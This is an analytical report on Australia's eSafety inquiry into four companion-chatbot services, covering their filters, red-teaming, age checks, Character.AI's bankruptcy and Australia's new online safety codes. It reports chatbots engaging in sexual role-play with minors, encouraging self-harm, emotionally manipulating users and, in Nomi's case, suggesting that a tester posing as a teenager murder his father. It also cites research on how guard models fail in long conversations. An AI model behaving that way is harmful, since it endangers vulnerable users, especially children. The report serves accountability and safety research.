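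Services that accept pictures also need to check what users upload. Character.AI used PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool, on all its image models to compare uploads with known abuse images. Chub AI used its own detector and one from the internet company Cloudflare, but only on some models. Chai did not let users upload images to chats.

Nomi accepted uploads but did not check them against known abuse images. It gave as its reasons that it did not train on images and that its service could not copy the likeness of a person in an uploaded picture. These limits may reduce the risk of someone using Nomi to make new abuse images of a real child, but they do not explain why Nomi left out a check that could have identified a user who already possessed abuse material.

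### A share of models is not a share of conversations

Nomi also shows why the percentage of models with a given check can mislead. Its proprietary model, which eSafety calls its main one, had no prompt checks for self-harm or pornography and no output check for pornography. If this model handled 90% of all messages, Nomi could accurately report that 50% of its models checked prompts for self-harm, even though no more than 10% of users' messages were checked.

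The 90% is only an illustration, because eSafety did not publish how much each model was used. But Nomi said it used keyword blocklists on some of its image and video models and relied on its language model to recognise distress. Its filters may therefore have covered images and video better than ordinary written conversation. That would fit the outside tests, since those in which Nomi engaged in violent or sexual role-play all took place in text.

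A better measure would be the share of messages that were checked by a working filter, with separate figures for text and images. A company could calculate this from its own records without revealing how the filter works.

### Red-teaming

All four companies said they red-teamed at least some of their models. Character.AI said it regularly red-teamed every model in production. Chai said it tested each model before release, then regularly retested its models and the platform as a whole. Chub AI and Nomi tested only some of their models. None of the four used any of the formal AI safety frameworks eSafety listed, although Character.AI said its work followed their underlying principles.

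Chai and Character.AI said they retrained their classifiers after testing revealed weaknesses. Character.AI also identified new classifiers, updated its safety policies and adjusted its models. Nomi changed its system prompts to filter CSEA material better and said it held back models that failed its self-harm checks. Chub AI made no changes in response to red-teaming during the three months.

Nomi also said that thousands of beta testers had checked its proprietary model for CSEA and self-harm problems. A large group may find failures that a seven-person company would miss. But beta testers may not be trained to look for dangerous behaviour, and the published summary does not describe what Nomi asked them to do.

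eSafety regards red-teaming every model as best practice but accepts that a company may lack the skills, money or staff for it. That is a fair point about small companies. They could also run fewer models, or at least start with the one that most users talk to.

### What the companies knew about their error rates

The companies' answers to eSafety about error rates suggest that at least two of them did not know how well their filters worked. Chub AI had no error rates. Nomi said it had measured error rates for some of its tools more than a year earlier but no longer kept the figures, and it did not know the rates for others. In some cases it cited red-teaming as a way of checking the tools. Chai rated its tools' errors as high, medium or low.

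Character.AI said its methods did not produce an error rate. Instead, it estimated how common harmful material was, tracked how much its classifiers filtered, and measured precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that a filter catches).

Character.AI's answer is better than it sounds, because a simple error rate can be misleading. If 100 out of 10,000 messages are harmful, a filter that never flags anything has an error rate of only 1%, but its recall is zero because it catches none of the harmful messages. Precision and recall are more useful measures. Character.AI evidently measured both, but the published summary does not include the results.

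*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for conversations with AI assistants. It caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies when limited to flagging no more than 5% of safe ones. The next-best systems caught about 66% of each.

Even those figures would cause difficulties on a busy service. If 100 of 10,000 replies were harmful, the filter would catch about 93 of them but could also flag up to 495 harmless ones. Human reviewers might be able to identify the harmless replies. If the service automatically blocked every flagged reply, users would lose up to one in 20 harmless replies, and the company would be tempted to loosen the filter.

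### How filters perform in long role-play

The best outside evidence on deployed services comes from Wei and colleagues, who tested 16 character platforms, including Character.AI and Chub AI. They asked 100 popular characters on each platform 5,000 questions designed to draw out unsafe answers, then asked 100 other characters the same questions. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for general-purpose models.

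The safest platform gave unsafe answers to nearly 39% of the questions, so Character.AI and Chub AI must each have done at least that badly. The questions covered 16 subjects, including fraud and misinformation, which the filters in eSafety's inquiry were not necessarily meant to catch. The results on adult content are more relevant to children. Platforms and characters that were not supposed to produce it did so for an average of 46% of the questions on that subject. Wei and colleagues also found that on half the platforms, popular characters were significantly less safe than the others, which may give companies a commercial reason not to tighten their filters.

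Those tests started a new chat for each question. Longer conversations appear to be riskier. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play a user and push another, playing a companion, towards a particular kind of harm. They ran 1,300 scenarios with each of ten companion models. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven. In 84% of the seven-exchange conversations that became unsafe, the first harmful reply came after the companion's opening reply.

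After seven exchanges, 5% of conversations with the safest model were unsafe, compared with 58% for the least safe. Chub AI's approach of picking safer models therefore has some merit, although even the safest model sometimes failed. Real companion chats run far beyond seven exchanges, but few users press as deliberately as the simulated users did.

Liao and colleagues then tested whether existing guard models, which are classifiers built to detect unsafe text, would flag the harmful replies. A score of 100 meant that a model found every case and raised no false alarms. For replies involving self-harm, three widely available guard models scored 27, 15 and 0. A model got credit only if it identified the correct kind of harm, so it may have flagged some of these replies as another kind. When the models only had to separate safe from unsafe replies, they still scored only 59, 26 and 44.

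A guard model that the researchers trained on similar simulated conversations scored 77 on that simpler task, but 59 on real conversations with Replika. Training a filter on companion chats helps, but a good result on simulated conversations may not carry over to real ones.

Emotional harm is also difficult to detect. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for problems such as manipulation and encouragement of social isolation. It caught 59% of the concerning replies and wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable ones. An off-the-shelf guard model caught none of the concerning replies. These figures are only a rough guide, because the test used single exchanges and one clinician decided which replies were concerning.

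Fiction makes false alarms more likely. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested how well 20 language models classified 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. Some models misclassified a harmless adventure story, in which a character escapes from kidnappers, as physical aggression. The share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged ranged from 3% to 90%, depending on the model.

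Those rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Ren and colleagues selected conversations that at least four of six models had labelled unsafe. The comparison between types of content is more informative. Models were usually right when they labelled a conversation as sexual, but 17 of the 20 were wrong more than a fifth of the time when they labelled one as involving self-harm. A company that reliably filters sexual content may therefore still be poor at recognising suicidal users.

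Filters also miss more harmful content as texts get longer. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed harmful passages in otherwise harmless text and tested 15 guard models and settings. On average, these caught 73% of the harmful passages in texts of about 250 words but only 23% in texts of about 32,000 words. The main reason was dilution, as the harmful passage made up a smaller share of the text the model had to judge. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) likewise found that language models became worse at identifying harmful sentences as texts grew longer and more mixed.

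Chen and colleagues used Wikipedia passages as the harmless text, so the exact figures may not apply to role-play, but companion services face the same difficulty. A filter that checks messages one at a time can miss gradual grooming, while one that checks the whole conversation at once may overlook a single harmful message. Chen and colleagues improved detection by dividing long texts into smaller pieces and checking each one. A service could combine this with a separate check on the direction of the whole conversation. eSafety did not publish how much of a conversation each company's filters check at once.

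## What the four companies changed, October 2025 to December 2026

By the time eSafety published its report in March 2026, Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to under-18s, Chai had put its chat behind a paywall in Australia, Chub AI had withdrawn from the country, and Nomi had promised better age checks. In its press release, eSafety called these moves "positive developments". They differ greatly in how well they protect children. Character.AI, which did the most, filed for bankruptcy seven months after the report.

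### Character.AI's ban on chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it limited users it identified as minors to two hours a day. Teenagers kept the other features, such as making images, videos and stories with characters, and could still read their old chats.

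The ban on open-ended chats goes further than any filter when the company knows a child's age. It would have prevented every harmful reply that ParentsTogether Action recorded, because they all came in such chats with accounts registered to children.

It also took away something some teenagers had come to depend on. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that children might harm themselves when they lost access, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company replied that it had consulted experts in teen online safety, cut chat time in advance, and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. The warning is a good reason to end chat gradually, but not to keep it.

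Child safety advocates praised the ban, but the planned age checks raised questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The checks matter because the ban applies only to users the company identifies as under 18.

Character.AI first infers each user's age from account data and behaviour. One clue is the type of character the user chooses to talk to, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Users who seem to be adults don't have to do anything. The company moves those who seem to be under 18 to the restricted version, and anyone who objects can take a selfie to show they are an adult. If the selfie is inconclusive, an outside company, Persona, asks for an identity document, which Character.AI says it never sees (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

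This arrangement spares most adults a selfie, but a teenager whom the company mistakes for an adult at the first step never has to take one. Suppose, for illustration, that the company correctly flagged 80% of the teenagers who had registered as adults. If all those flagged then took a selfie and the software wrongly passed 10% of them, the system would keep 72% of the teenagers who had registered as adults out of chat. A perfect selfie check would raise that only to 80%. The first step is probably least reliable for new accounts, which have little history to analyse, so a teenager who loses one account may be able to start again with another.

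Character.AI introduced age checks later for Australian children than for American ones. On 25 November 2025 the checks were running only in the United States, and PiunikaWeb reported that users in New Zealand, Canada and Brazil had said on a forum that nothing had changed for them. eSafety's app guide gives that date for the end of under-18 chat, but according to eSafety's March 2026 report, Character.AI withdrew chat from Australian children in early 2026, when it also introduced age assurance there. One possible explanation is that the ban at first covered only Australians who had given an age under 18. If so, a 15-year-old who had entered an adult's date of birth could have kept chatting for weeks or months.

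Age assurance addressed the main gap eSafety had found at Character.AI, its reliance on users to state their own age. Other gaps may have remained. eSafety's list of the company's changes includes work on sentiment analysis, but nothing about users who asked for new CSEA material. The company had neither suspended nor reported these users for the request alone. Later in 2026, the company outlined measures to direct users with suicidal thoughts to support and to monitor conversations more closely, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

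### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 to sell the business under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind down the service if it found no suitable buyer.

Character.AI would have been unprofitable even without its legal costs, which the company said had contributed to its bankruptcy. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, according to court figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month.

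The bankruptcy matters for children because a new owner could undo the changes. Forty US attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, asked the court to ensure that any sale protected children, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). They argued that users could get around the chat ban and that it did not cover the Stories feature. They also warned that the ban was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

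The contract that Character Technologies signed on 16 November with a prospective buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, did little to remove that risk. In it, Character Technologies made statements about age assurance and minors, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no safety rules after that, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The buyer is a new company owned by a New York venture fund, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

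Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, over three times the price in the November contract. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character Technologies said the buyer was committed to maintaining the service's safety and privacy standards. This public assurance is weaker than a contractual duty, although the final terms may differ from those of November. Any owner would also have to follow the codes in Australia.

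The company also said, "No accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data, will be transferred". Eight days earlier, 42 attorneys general had opposed the planned sale of private chats, including those from more than 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale*, 2026).

The company can exclude only the accounts it knows or believes to be children's. In their October notice, the attorneys general said the company had probably misclassified a significant amount of children's data as adult data, because it lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. For example, a 14-year-old might have registered as a 20-year-old in 2024 and left before the checks began. Unless the company later corrected the age, the buyer would receive that child's chats along with the adults', including any sexual role-play or messages about self-harm.

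The sale still needed court approval in early December. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month. State regulators still opposed it, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

### Chai's paywall

Chai told eSafety that as of 8 March 2026 it did "not provide free access to Chai in Australia". Australians could still download the app, but they needed a paid subscription to chat.

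A paywall does not verify age, because a 15-year-old can pay with a debit card or a gift card. A younger child may have a phone on which a parent has saved a card. When a user subscribes through an app store, Apple or Google handles the payment, so Chai may learn nothing about the person who paid.

The paywall probably keeps many children out. It stops those who are only curious, and the charge may alert a parent. Some families also set their children's phones to require a parent's approval for purchases. But the children most attached to a character are the most likely to find a way to pay, and they may also be at the greatest risk.

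Chai's main weakness in 2025 was that it took no action when it found a user under 18. Charging for the service does not correct that, and a child who subscribes gets the same adult service as everyone else. In its list of improvements, eSafety credits Character.AI and Nomi with age assurance but describes Chai's change only as a restriction on free access.

Chai also reported working on redirecting some harmful prompts in real time and upgrading its system for user reports. Redirection is the more useful of the two for children because it can work during a private conversation that nobody else will see or report.

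### Nomi's promise

Nomi committed to "implementing further age assurance functionality", according to eSafety's press release, which gives no method or date. In early March 2026, the company had said it planned to comply with the new codes but did not elaborate, Reuters reported in *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026).

Neither statement is specific enough to test. Nomi's small staff does not by itself explain the delay, because a company can buy age checks from a supplier, as Character.AI did from Persona.

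After the reporting period, Nomi added a hidden instruction to each of its companions to reject child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material and encouragement of self-harm.

The instruction is easy to add and applies to every companion, whereas Nomi's filters had covered only some of its models. But language models do not always follow their instructions, especially in long role-play. A separate output filter could catch a reply that broke the rule, but in 2025 half of Nomi's models had no such filter for CSEA material.

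Telling a companion not to encourage self-harm does not ensure that it gives a suicidal user a crisis line number. eSafety credits Nomi with better detection of CSEA and self-harm material, but the only specific change it describes is this instruction, which tells the model to refuse such material and does not add a separate way to detect it.

### Chub AI's withdrawal

Chub AI made the most complete change by withdrawing from Australia. It geo-blocked the country on 1 October 2025, during its talks with eSafety and before the formal notice, although the regulator presents the withdrawal in its press release as following the notice process.

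A geo-block relies on the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The service looks up the country associated with that address and refuses access if it is on its list of blocked countries.

Blocking access from Australia solved all the problems eSafety had found at Chub AI, for Australians who do not try to get around the block. The company no longer had to filter replies or respond to distressed users in Australia, because it no longer served them. Adults also lost the service, including those who had used it lawfully.

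People can get around such a block with a VPN. Some Australians already knew this because Chub AI had advised using one. The block still stops people who do not have a VPN or do not think the service is worth the trouble.

The block also does not affect what people in other countries create with Chub AI, including sexual material about children. The service ran on models that others had published for anyone to use, so Australians could look for a similar service elsewhere. Few Australian children had used Chub AI in any case.

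Other companies also chose to leave. HammerAI, another companion service, told Reuters that it would initially block Australia to comply with the codes. Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites* reported that Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, blocked Australian users when the codes took effect. For a small company with few Australian customers, leaving may be cheaper than building an age check.

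### Reactions to the report

Alena Radina, a media researcher writing for UTS two days after the report came out, said it had "thrown the ball back into the tech giants' court". She accepted eSafety's findings without discussing the lack of verification, and emphasised that the regulator could now monitor whether companies followed the new codes.

Lisa Given, who directs a research centre on AI and information at RMIT University in Melbourne, had commented three weeks earlier on Reuters' own review of AI services. She told Reuters that most of these tools "are being designed without a view to potential harms". Her criticism also applies to much of what the four companies did next. Age checks, a paywall and a geo-block control who can use a service, but they do not make the characters safer for a child who gets in.

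### How far eSafety caused the changes

eSafety has the strongest claim to Chub AI's withdrawal. The company left during talks with the regulator, and it blocked Australia specifically, which pressure from US courts or regulators would not explain. The talks may not have been the only reason, since Australia's standard on unlawful material already applied and the age-restricted codes were on their way.

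Character.AI announced its chat ban for children 13 days after receiving eSafety's notice, but by then it was also facing lawsuits from US families and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the decision to the lawsuits and to growing pressure from lawmakers. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, according to SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025).

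The company's announcement did not mention the lawsuits, as Futurism pointed out. This omission is weak evidence that the lawsuits played no part, because a company defending itself in court has good reason not to link a safety change to the case against it.

eSafety was one of the regulators asking questions, and Character.AI had seen its draft notice by mid-September. But Australia had fewer than 1% of the service's users, going by the reported figures of nearly 160,000 a month there and more than 20 million worldwide. The company is unlikely to have banned teenagers everywhere mainly because of Australia.

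Australian rules more plausibly explain when the age checks reached Australia. Character.AI introduced them there in early 2026, around the time the codes were due to take effect. According to an eSafety briefing for a meeting planned for 23 September 2025, staff intended to tell the company that the codes would require age assurance for services with the highest risk of exposing children to restricted material.

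The codes also look like the main reason for Chai's paywall, which applied to Australia and was in place the day before the codes took effect. Nomi's statement to Reuters was explicitly about complying with them. The notices may still have helped, because they made each company describe its weaknesses to the regulator that would enforce the codes. Chai told eSafety about its paywall when it was consulted on the report and knew publication was near.

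Comparing the four companies with other services gives some idea of what the notices added. A week before the codes took effect, Reuters reviewed 50 popular text-based AI products and found that nine had introduced or announced age assurance. Another 11 had filters for all users or planned to block Australia, and the remaining 30 had taken no apparent steps. Three-quarters of the companion chatbots had no working or planned filters or age assurance.

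All four companies that received notices had made or promised some change by late March, a much better record than Reuters found more widely. The comparison is rough because eSafety counted Chai's paywall and Nomi's vague promise, while Reuters looked for filters, age assurance or a block. Character.AI was also under exceptional pressure in the United States. The difference is consistent with the notices having some effect beyond that of the codes, but eSafety chose only four companies, and not at random, so the comparison can't measure that effect.

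## The codes in force since 9 March 2026 and their enforcement

Since 9 March 2026, a company whose chatbot poses a high risk of producing pornography or self-harm material for Australian children has had to check users' ages before letting them generate such material. The rule comes from one of six industry codes that eSafety registered in September 2025. In its announcement, eSafety noted that many companion chatbots could hold sexually explicit conversations with minors (Medianet, 2025). The older Unlawful Material Codes and Standards apply alongside the new codes.

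### How the codes class a companion chatbot

A service follows the code that best matches its main purpose. A companion chatbot whose users talk to characters rather than to one another would normally count as a designated internet service, a broad category of websites and apps that includes AI generators. The code for that category, eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025), classes a service as "high impact generative AI" if it can generate restricted material and its controls do not make the risk of this "immaterial". A note in the code confirms that the class includes companion chatbots that meet this definition. An AI assistant with weak controls belongs to the same class, because the definition does not depend on whether the chatbot plays a friend.

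The terms common to all the codes, in eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), define five categories of restricted material:

- online pornography, which is mainly sexually explicit images and video;
- high-impact sexually explicit material, which includes written descriptions of sex;
- self-harm material, which encourages or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders;
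- high-impact violence material, meaning real or realistic images of shocking violence or gore;
- violence instruction material, which encourages or explains how to kill or seriously injure someone.

The second category matters most for companion chatbots because so much of their output is written role-play. The rules on written violence are looser and do not restrict a gory story, but they probably would restrict Nomi's suggestion that Samuel McCarthy, who was posing as a teenager to test it, murder his father.

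None of the code's categories covers emotional manipulation. A company would not breach the code by letting characters complain of feeling abandoned, as some did in ParentsTogether Action's tests, as long as the replies contained nothing explicit and did not encourage self-harm. The later Digital Duty of Care is broader.

Few companion services could claim that the risk of restricted material is immaterial. In its guidance, eSafety interprets "immaterial" as a very low likelihood, because it considers the consequences almost always significant. It also describes "virtual girlfriend apps" as more likely to be high-risk. Wei and colleagues found that chatbots often break bans in the terms of service, so such a ban is not enough to show a low risk.

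A company in this class must assess the risk that Australian children will generate each category of material on its service. A high risk puts the service in Tier 1 for that category, a moderate risk in Tier 2 and a low risk in Tier 3. The company must consider whether it permits the material, how many Australian children are likely to use the service and what safeguards it has. It must also record its reasons. The first assessment was due by 9 September 2026.

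Companies have an incentive to rate themselves leniently, but their rating is not final. The tier depends on the criteria in the code, and eSafety can require a company to explain its rating. According to the guidance, a company that falls between two tiers should choose the higher one. A service whose main purpose is to generate one of the restricted categories is automatically in Tier 1 for that category.

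Chai and Nomi, as they operated in 2025, would have had difficulty avoiding Tier 1 for sexually explicit material, because they permitted sexual conversations and had no robust way to keep children out. Character.AI prohibited and filtered pornography, so it would have had a better case for Tier 2, although its popularity with teenagers would have counted against it.

Different codes apply to a companion built into a social network or a messaging app. eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) and *Schedule 5* (2025), which covers messaging, dating and gaming services, both require a separate risk assessment for the companion feature. Their definition covers only features designed to simulate a personal relationship, such as a friendship or a romance, not assistants meant for completing tasks.

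### What each tier requires

Measure 10.1 of the designated internet services code applies to Tier 1 services. "Where technically feasible and reasonably practicable", the company must introduce age assurance and access controls "before providing access to the service or being able to generate" the restricted material. Measure 10.19 requires the same steps "before providing access to online pornography and/or self-harm material" that users can find on the service without generating it, such as explicit pictures in a catalogue of characters.

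The company must take reasonable steps to assess whether a user is at least 18. Neither self-declaration nor a clause in the terms of service banning children is enough on its own. Acceptable methods include photo identification, face estimation, credit card checks, confirmation by a parent, and inference from data about the user. A company can also rely on a check another company has already made.

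eSafety sets no minimum accuracy for these methods and expects each company to decide what error rate is acceptable for its own service. This lets companies adopt better technology as it appears, but it also makes it harder to say when a weak check becomes a breach.

Chai's paywall in Australia probably does not meet the requirement by itself. The code accepts credit card checks, but children can pay without a credit card. Chai could still comply, for example by relying on a suitable age check by the app store.

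A Tier 2 company can either check ages or block the restricted material for everyone. If it chooses to block the material, measure 10.2 requires it to have systems that "prevent the service from being used to generate outputs that contain" it. The company must also test its models regularly and promptly deal with the weaknesses it finds. Chub AI made no changes in response to red-teaming during the reporting period, so it would have had trouble meeting the requirement to deal with weaknesses promptly. Tier 3 services have none of these duties.

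The code is meant to protect people under 18, so a Tier 1 company with effective age checks can still let adults generate sexual material. Measure 10.1 also does not stop that company's chatbot from encouraging a suicidal adult to self-harm.

The duty to provide crisis information is weak, even for children. Under measure 10.13, a Tier 1 service must have a dedicated place for safety information, including how to contact "third party services that may provide counselling and support". A help page could satisfy this. The code suggests pop-up notices as one way to raise awareness but does not require them. Unlike California's law, it also does not require a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

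### Which findings would break which rule

The table compares the companies' answers for July to September 2025 with the two sets of rules. The last column contains inferences from those answers, not findings by eSafety.

| Answer for July to September 2025 | Relevant rule | In force then? | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four relied on self-declaration or app store ratings | Code, measure 10.1 | No | Yes, for a Tier 1 service after 9 March 2026 |
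| Chai took no action when it found under-age users | Code, measure 10.1 | No | Yes, for a Tier 1 service after 9 March 2026 |
| Chub AI and Nomi ran models without filters for pornography or self-harm material | Code, measure 10.2 | No | Possibly, for a Tier 2 service that does not check ages |
| Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support | Code, measure 10.13 | No | Probably not, if a Tier 1 service has a suitable help page |
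| Chub AI and Nomi ran models without output checks for new CSEA material | Unlawful-material standard, section 22 | Yes | Possibly, if their other safeguards were not effective |
| Nomi suspended users for seven days after repeated attempts to obtain CSEA material | Unlawful-material standard, duty to close accounts | Yes | Probably, if the users were in Australia |
| Chai and Nomi did not warn users that seeking CSEA material was criminal | Unlawful-material standard, duty to warn | Yes | Possibly, if users in Australia were seeking images |
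| Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff | Unlawful-material standard; code, measure 10.7 | Standard only | Possibly, though part-time or outside staff may be enough |

Section 22 of the unlawful-material standard requires certain services to "effectively disrupt" and "effectively deter" attempts to use them for child sexual exploitation material. This duty covers new material as well as known images. Companies cannot avoid it by arguing that it is not technically feasible, but they have to use a particular technology only where appropriate. eSafety suggests steps such as blocking keywords, using machine learning to find suspicious material, warning users and stopping banned users from returning.

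A missing filter is therefore not automatically a breach, because the company may have other effective safeguards. Chub AI, for example, could cite its blocklist, but without output checks it would have had little evidence that the blocklist worked.

### From a direction to a penalty

The two sets of rules also differ in how quickly a company can face a penalty. If a company breaches a standard, eSafety can ask the Federal Court for a penalty straight away. If it breaches a code, eSafety can give it a written direction to comply, and a court can impose a penalty if the company disobeys. A company that had no age checks in April 2026 would normally get a chance to add them before facing a penalty.

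The maximum penalty is 30,000 penalty units for an individual and five times that for a corporation. At A$330 a unit, the corporate maximum is A$49.5 million per contravention, which is 60 times the A$825,000 maximum for failing to answer a transparency notice.

eSafety has several other options, including formal warnings, infringement notices, injunctions and undertakings that a court can enforce. In extreme cases, it can ask the Federal Court to order a company to stop providing a service in Australia. For that, the company must have broken the relevant rules at least twice in 12 months, and the service must pose a significant risk to community safety.

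Under the new codes, a company with reasonable grounds for missing the March deadline, such as an engineering change that takes months, was not in breach if it could satisfy eSafety that it was working towards compliance by 9 September 2026. Nomi's promise of further age assurance in March 2026 might have helped it, but only if the company could also show reasonable grounds for the delay and real progress.

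According to eSafety's text of the common terms, one explicit reply to a child does not by itself prove a breach either, because safeguards sometimes fail. Tests like those by ParentsTogether Action would be stronger evidence than a single screenshot because they could show that a safeguard failed repeatedly.

eSafety also cannot yet require routine compliance reports from these services. The earliest date for the first report is 9 March 2027, a year after the code took effect. Until then it has to rely on complaints, its own checks, requests for companies' risk assessments and its other powers to demand information.

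### App stores and search engines

Many companion services are small and foreign, so threatening to fine them may have little effect. Before the deadline, eSafety warned that it might also act against the "gatekeeper services" people use to find them, according to The Daily Perspective's *Australia Turns Its AI Crackdown on the Gatekeepers* (2026), an AI-written article based largely on Reuters' reporting.

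Since 9 September 2026, app stores have also had to check users' ages. If there is a high or medium risk that users will download apps rated 18+, the store must prevent Australian children from doing so. Apple, which had announced its checks in February, said it would use "reasonable methods" to stop minors downloading such apps but did not specify them. Google declined to comment to Reuters.

Stores must also "take appropriate action" if the maker of a high-impact app breaks its agreement with the store by failing to check ages, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' briefing *Phase 2 Online Safety Codes* (2025). Apple and Google had already removed OmeTV, a video chat service, from their Australian app stores in 2025 after eSafety contacted them. Removal from both stores can cut off most new users of a phone app, even if no fine is collected from its maker.

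The store checks work only if the app has the right rating, and in 2025 Apple rated Chub AI 17+, just below the level that the duty covers. The checks also do not help when a child opens a service in a web browser or uses a phone that an adult has set up.

Search engines can reduce access to websites. Since 27 June 2026, they have had to apply safety measures to logged-in users who are likely to be children. eSafety can also send a search engine a notice to remove a service from its results, but people who know the address can still visit the site.

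### The enforcement record to November 2026

eSafety took its first action under the new codes on 19 May 2026, against a "nudify" service, which turns photographs of real people into sexually explicit fakes. eSafety (2026) said that by March the site was receiving nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia. The regulator had contacted the provider, an Argentina-based company, soon after the codes took effect but received no reply.

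In eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code*, the Commissioner classed the service as Tier 1 and found breaches of measures 10.1 and 10.19. She gave the company 14 days to comply. It had 30 days to ask eSafety to reconsider and could also apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal.

eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists a direction dated 16 June for breaches of the same two measures. As in May, the regulator withheld the names of the service and its provider on public safety grounds. Both cases show that eSafety will enforce the age-check rule against AI services, but the first did not involve a companion chatbot and the entry for the second does not describe the service.

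In a case dated 6 November, eSafety considered that an unnamed provider had failed to carry out risk assessments and to supply information about its risk profile on request. The provider came under the code for messaging, dating and gaming services. One of the clauses eSafety cited, 4.2(b), applies only to services with a companion chatbot feature, so eSafety evidently believed this service had one. The regulator does not allege in the entry that the feature produced harmful material.

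As of 20 November 2026, no published action named Character.AI, Nomi, Chai or Chub AI. This does not show that all four were complying, because eSafety withholds some names and may deal with a problem informally if it expects a quick solution. Chub AI had withdrawn from Australia before the codes took effect.

The regulator has also enforced the older rules, which included the CSEA duties that applied to companion chatbots in 2025. On 2 September 2025, during the reporting period, it recorded a case against an unnamed service under section 22 of the unlawful-material standard. In July 2026 it took Telegram to court over alleged failures to deal with terrorist material and other unlawful content, and in August it accepted an undertaking from the gaming platform Roblox on protections for children.

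Three published cases in just over eight months is low, given how few companion chatbots had filters or age checks in Reuters' review before the deadline. One-sixth of the companion chatbots in that review had no published email address for reporting suspected breaches, according to The Daily Perspective. Replika was among the services that had begun introducing age checks or filters. These figures do not show how many companies complied after the deadline.

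### Objections to mandatory age checks

Privacy is a particular concern with companion chatbots because users may tell them things they have told nobody else. A company that also collects a selfie or a passport could link those conversations to a real person, and a data breach could expose both.

eSafety replies that a company can check ages without keeping such records. It advises companies to collect as little personal information as possible and does not expect them to retain details of individual checks as proof of compliance. A company that accepted only government identification would probably fail the codes' fairness test. The codes also do not require a company to verify anyone's real identity, so a service can learn that a user is over 18 without learning their name.

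This answers much of the objection if companies follow the advice, but small companies may face weaker privacy rules. The codes apply to businesses of any size, but Squire Patton Boggs points out that Australia's Privacy Act may not bind those with annual revenue below A$3 million. A small companion service could therefore have to check ages without being bound by all the laws that protect the information it collects. Using a specialist supplier that returns only a yes or no would reduce the risk.

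Age checks can also keep adults who lack documents or look young from accessing lawful material. eSafety tells companies to avoid over-blocking, offer several ways to check age and let users appeal, with a person involved in the review. It also says companies may not need to check users again if existing data indicate with reasonable confidence that they are adults.

Those safeguards do not help adults when a company leaves Australia, as Chub AI did and HammerAI planned to do. The codes do not require companies to leave, and a service with a lawful adult audience could keep that audience by introducing age checks. But some small companies will choose to leave, so adults will lose some services that the codes were not meant to ban.

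DIGI, an industry group that helped draft the codes, presents them as a compromise. Its policy director, Jennifer Duxbury, said in AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids* that families would have stronger protections "without losing the benefits of digital services". Her claim is more plausible for services run by large companies, which can afford several kinds of age check, than for those run by small companies, which have to decide whether to stay in Australia.

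Teenagers can use a VPN to appear to be in a country without these rules. eSafety accepts that companies cannot stop every attempt, but expects them to take reasonable steps, such as detecting known VPN addresses or looking for conflicts between a user's internet address and other signs of location. A company is not in breach merely because some users get around a sound system. However, a company that advised Australians to "use a VPN", as Chub AI did in 2025, would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

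Many adults use VPNs for privacy or work, so a service that blocked all VPN users would exclude people who were not trying to avoid an age check. Asking VPN users to prove their age would be less restrictive.

Small companies can also argue that the rules are too demanding for them. The codes partly allow for this, because measures should be proportionate to a company's size and capacity as well as to the risk. But a small team, such as Nomi's, can still run a high-risk service.

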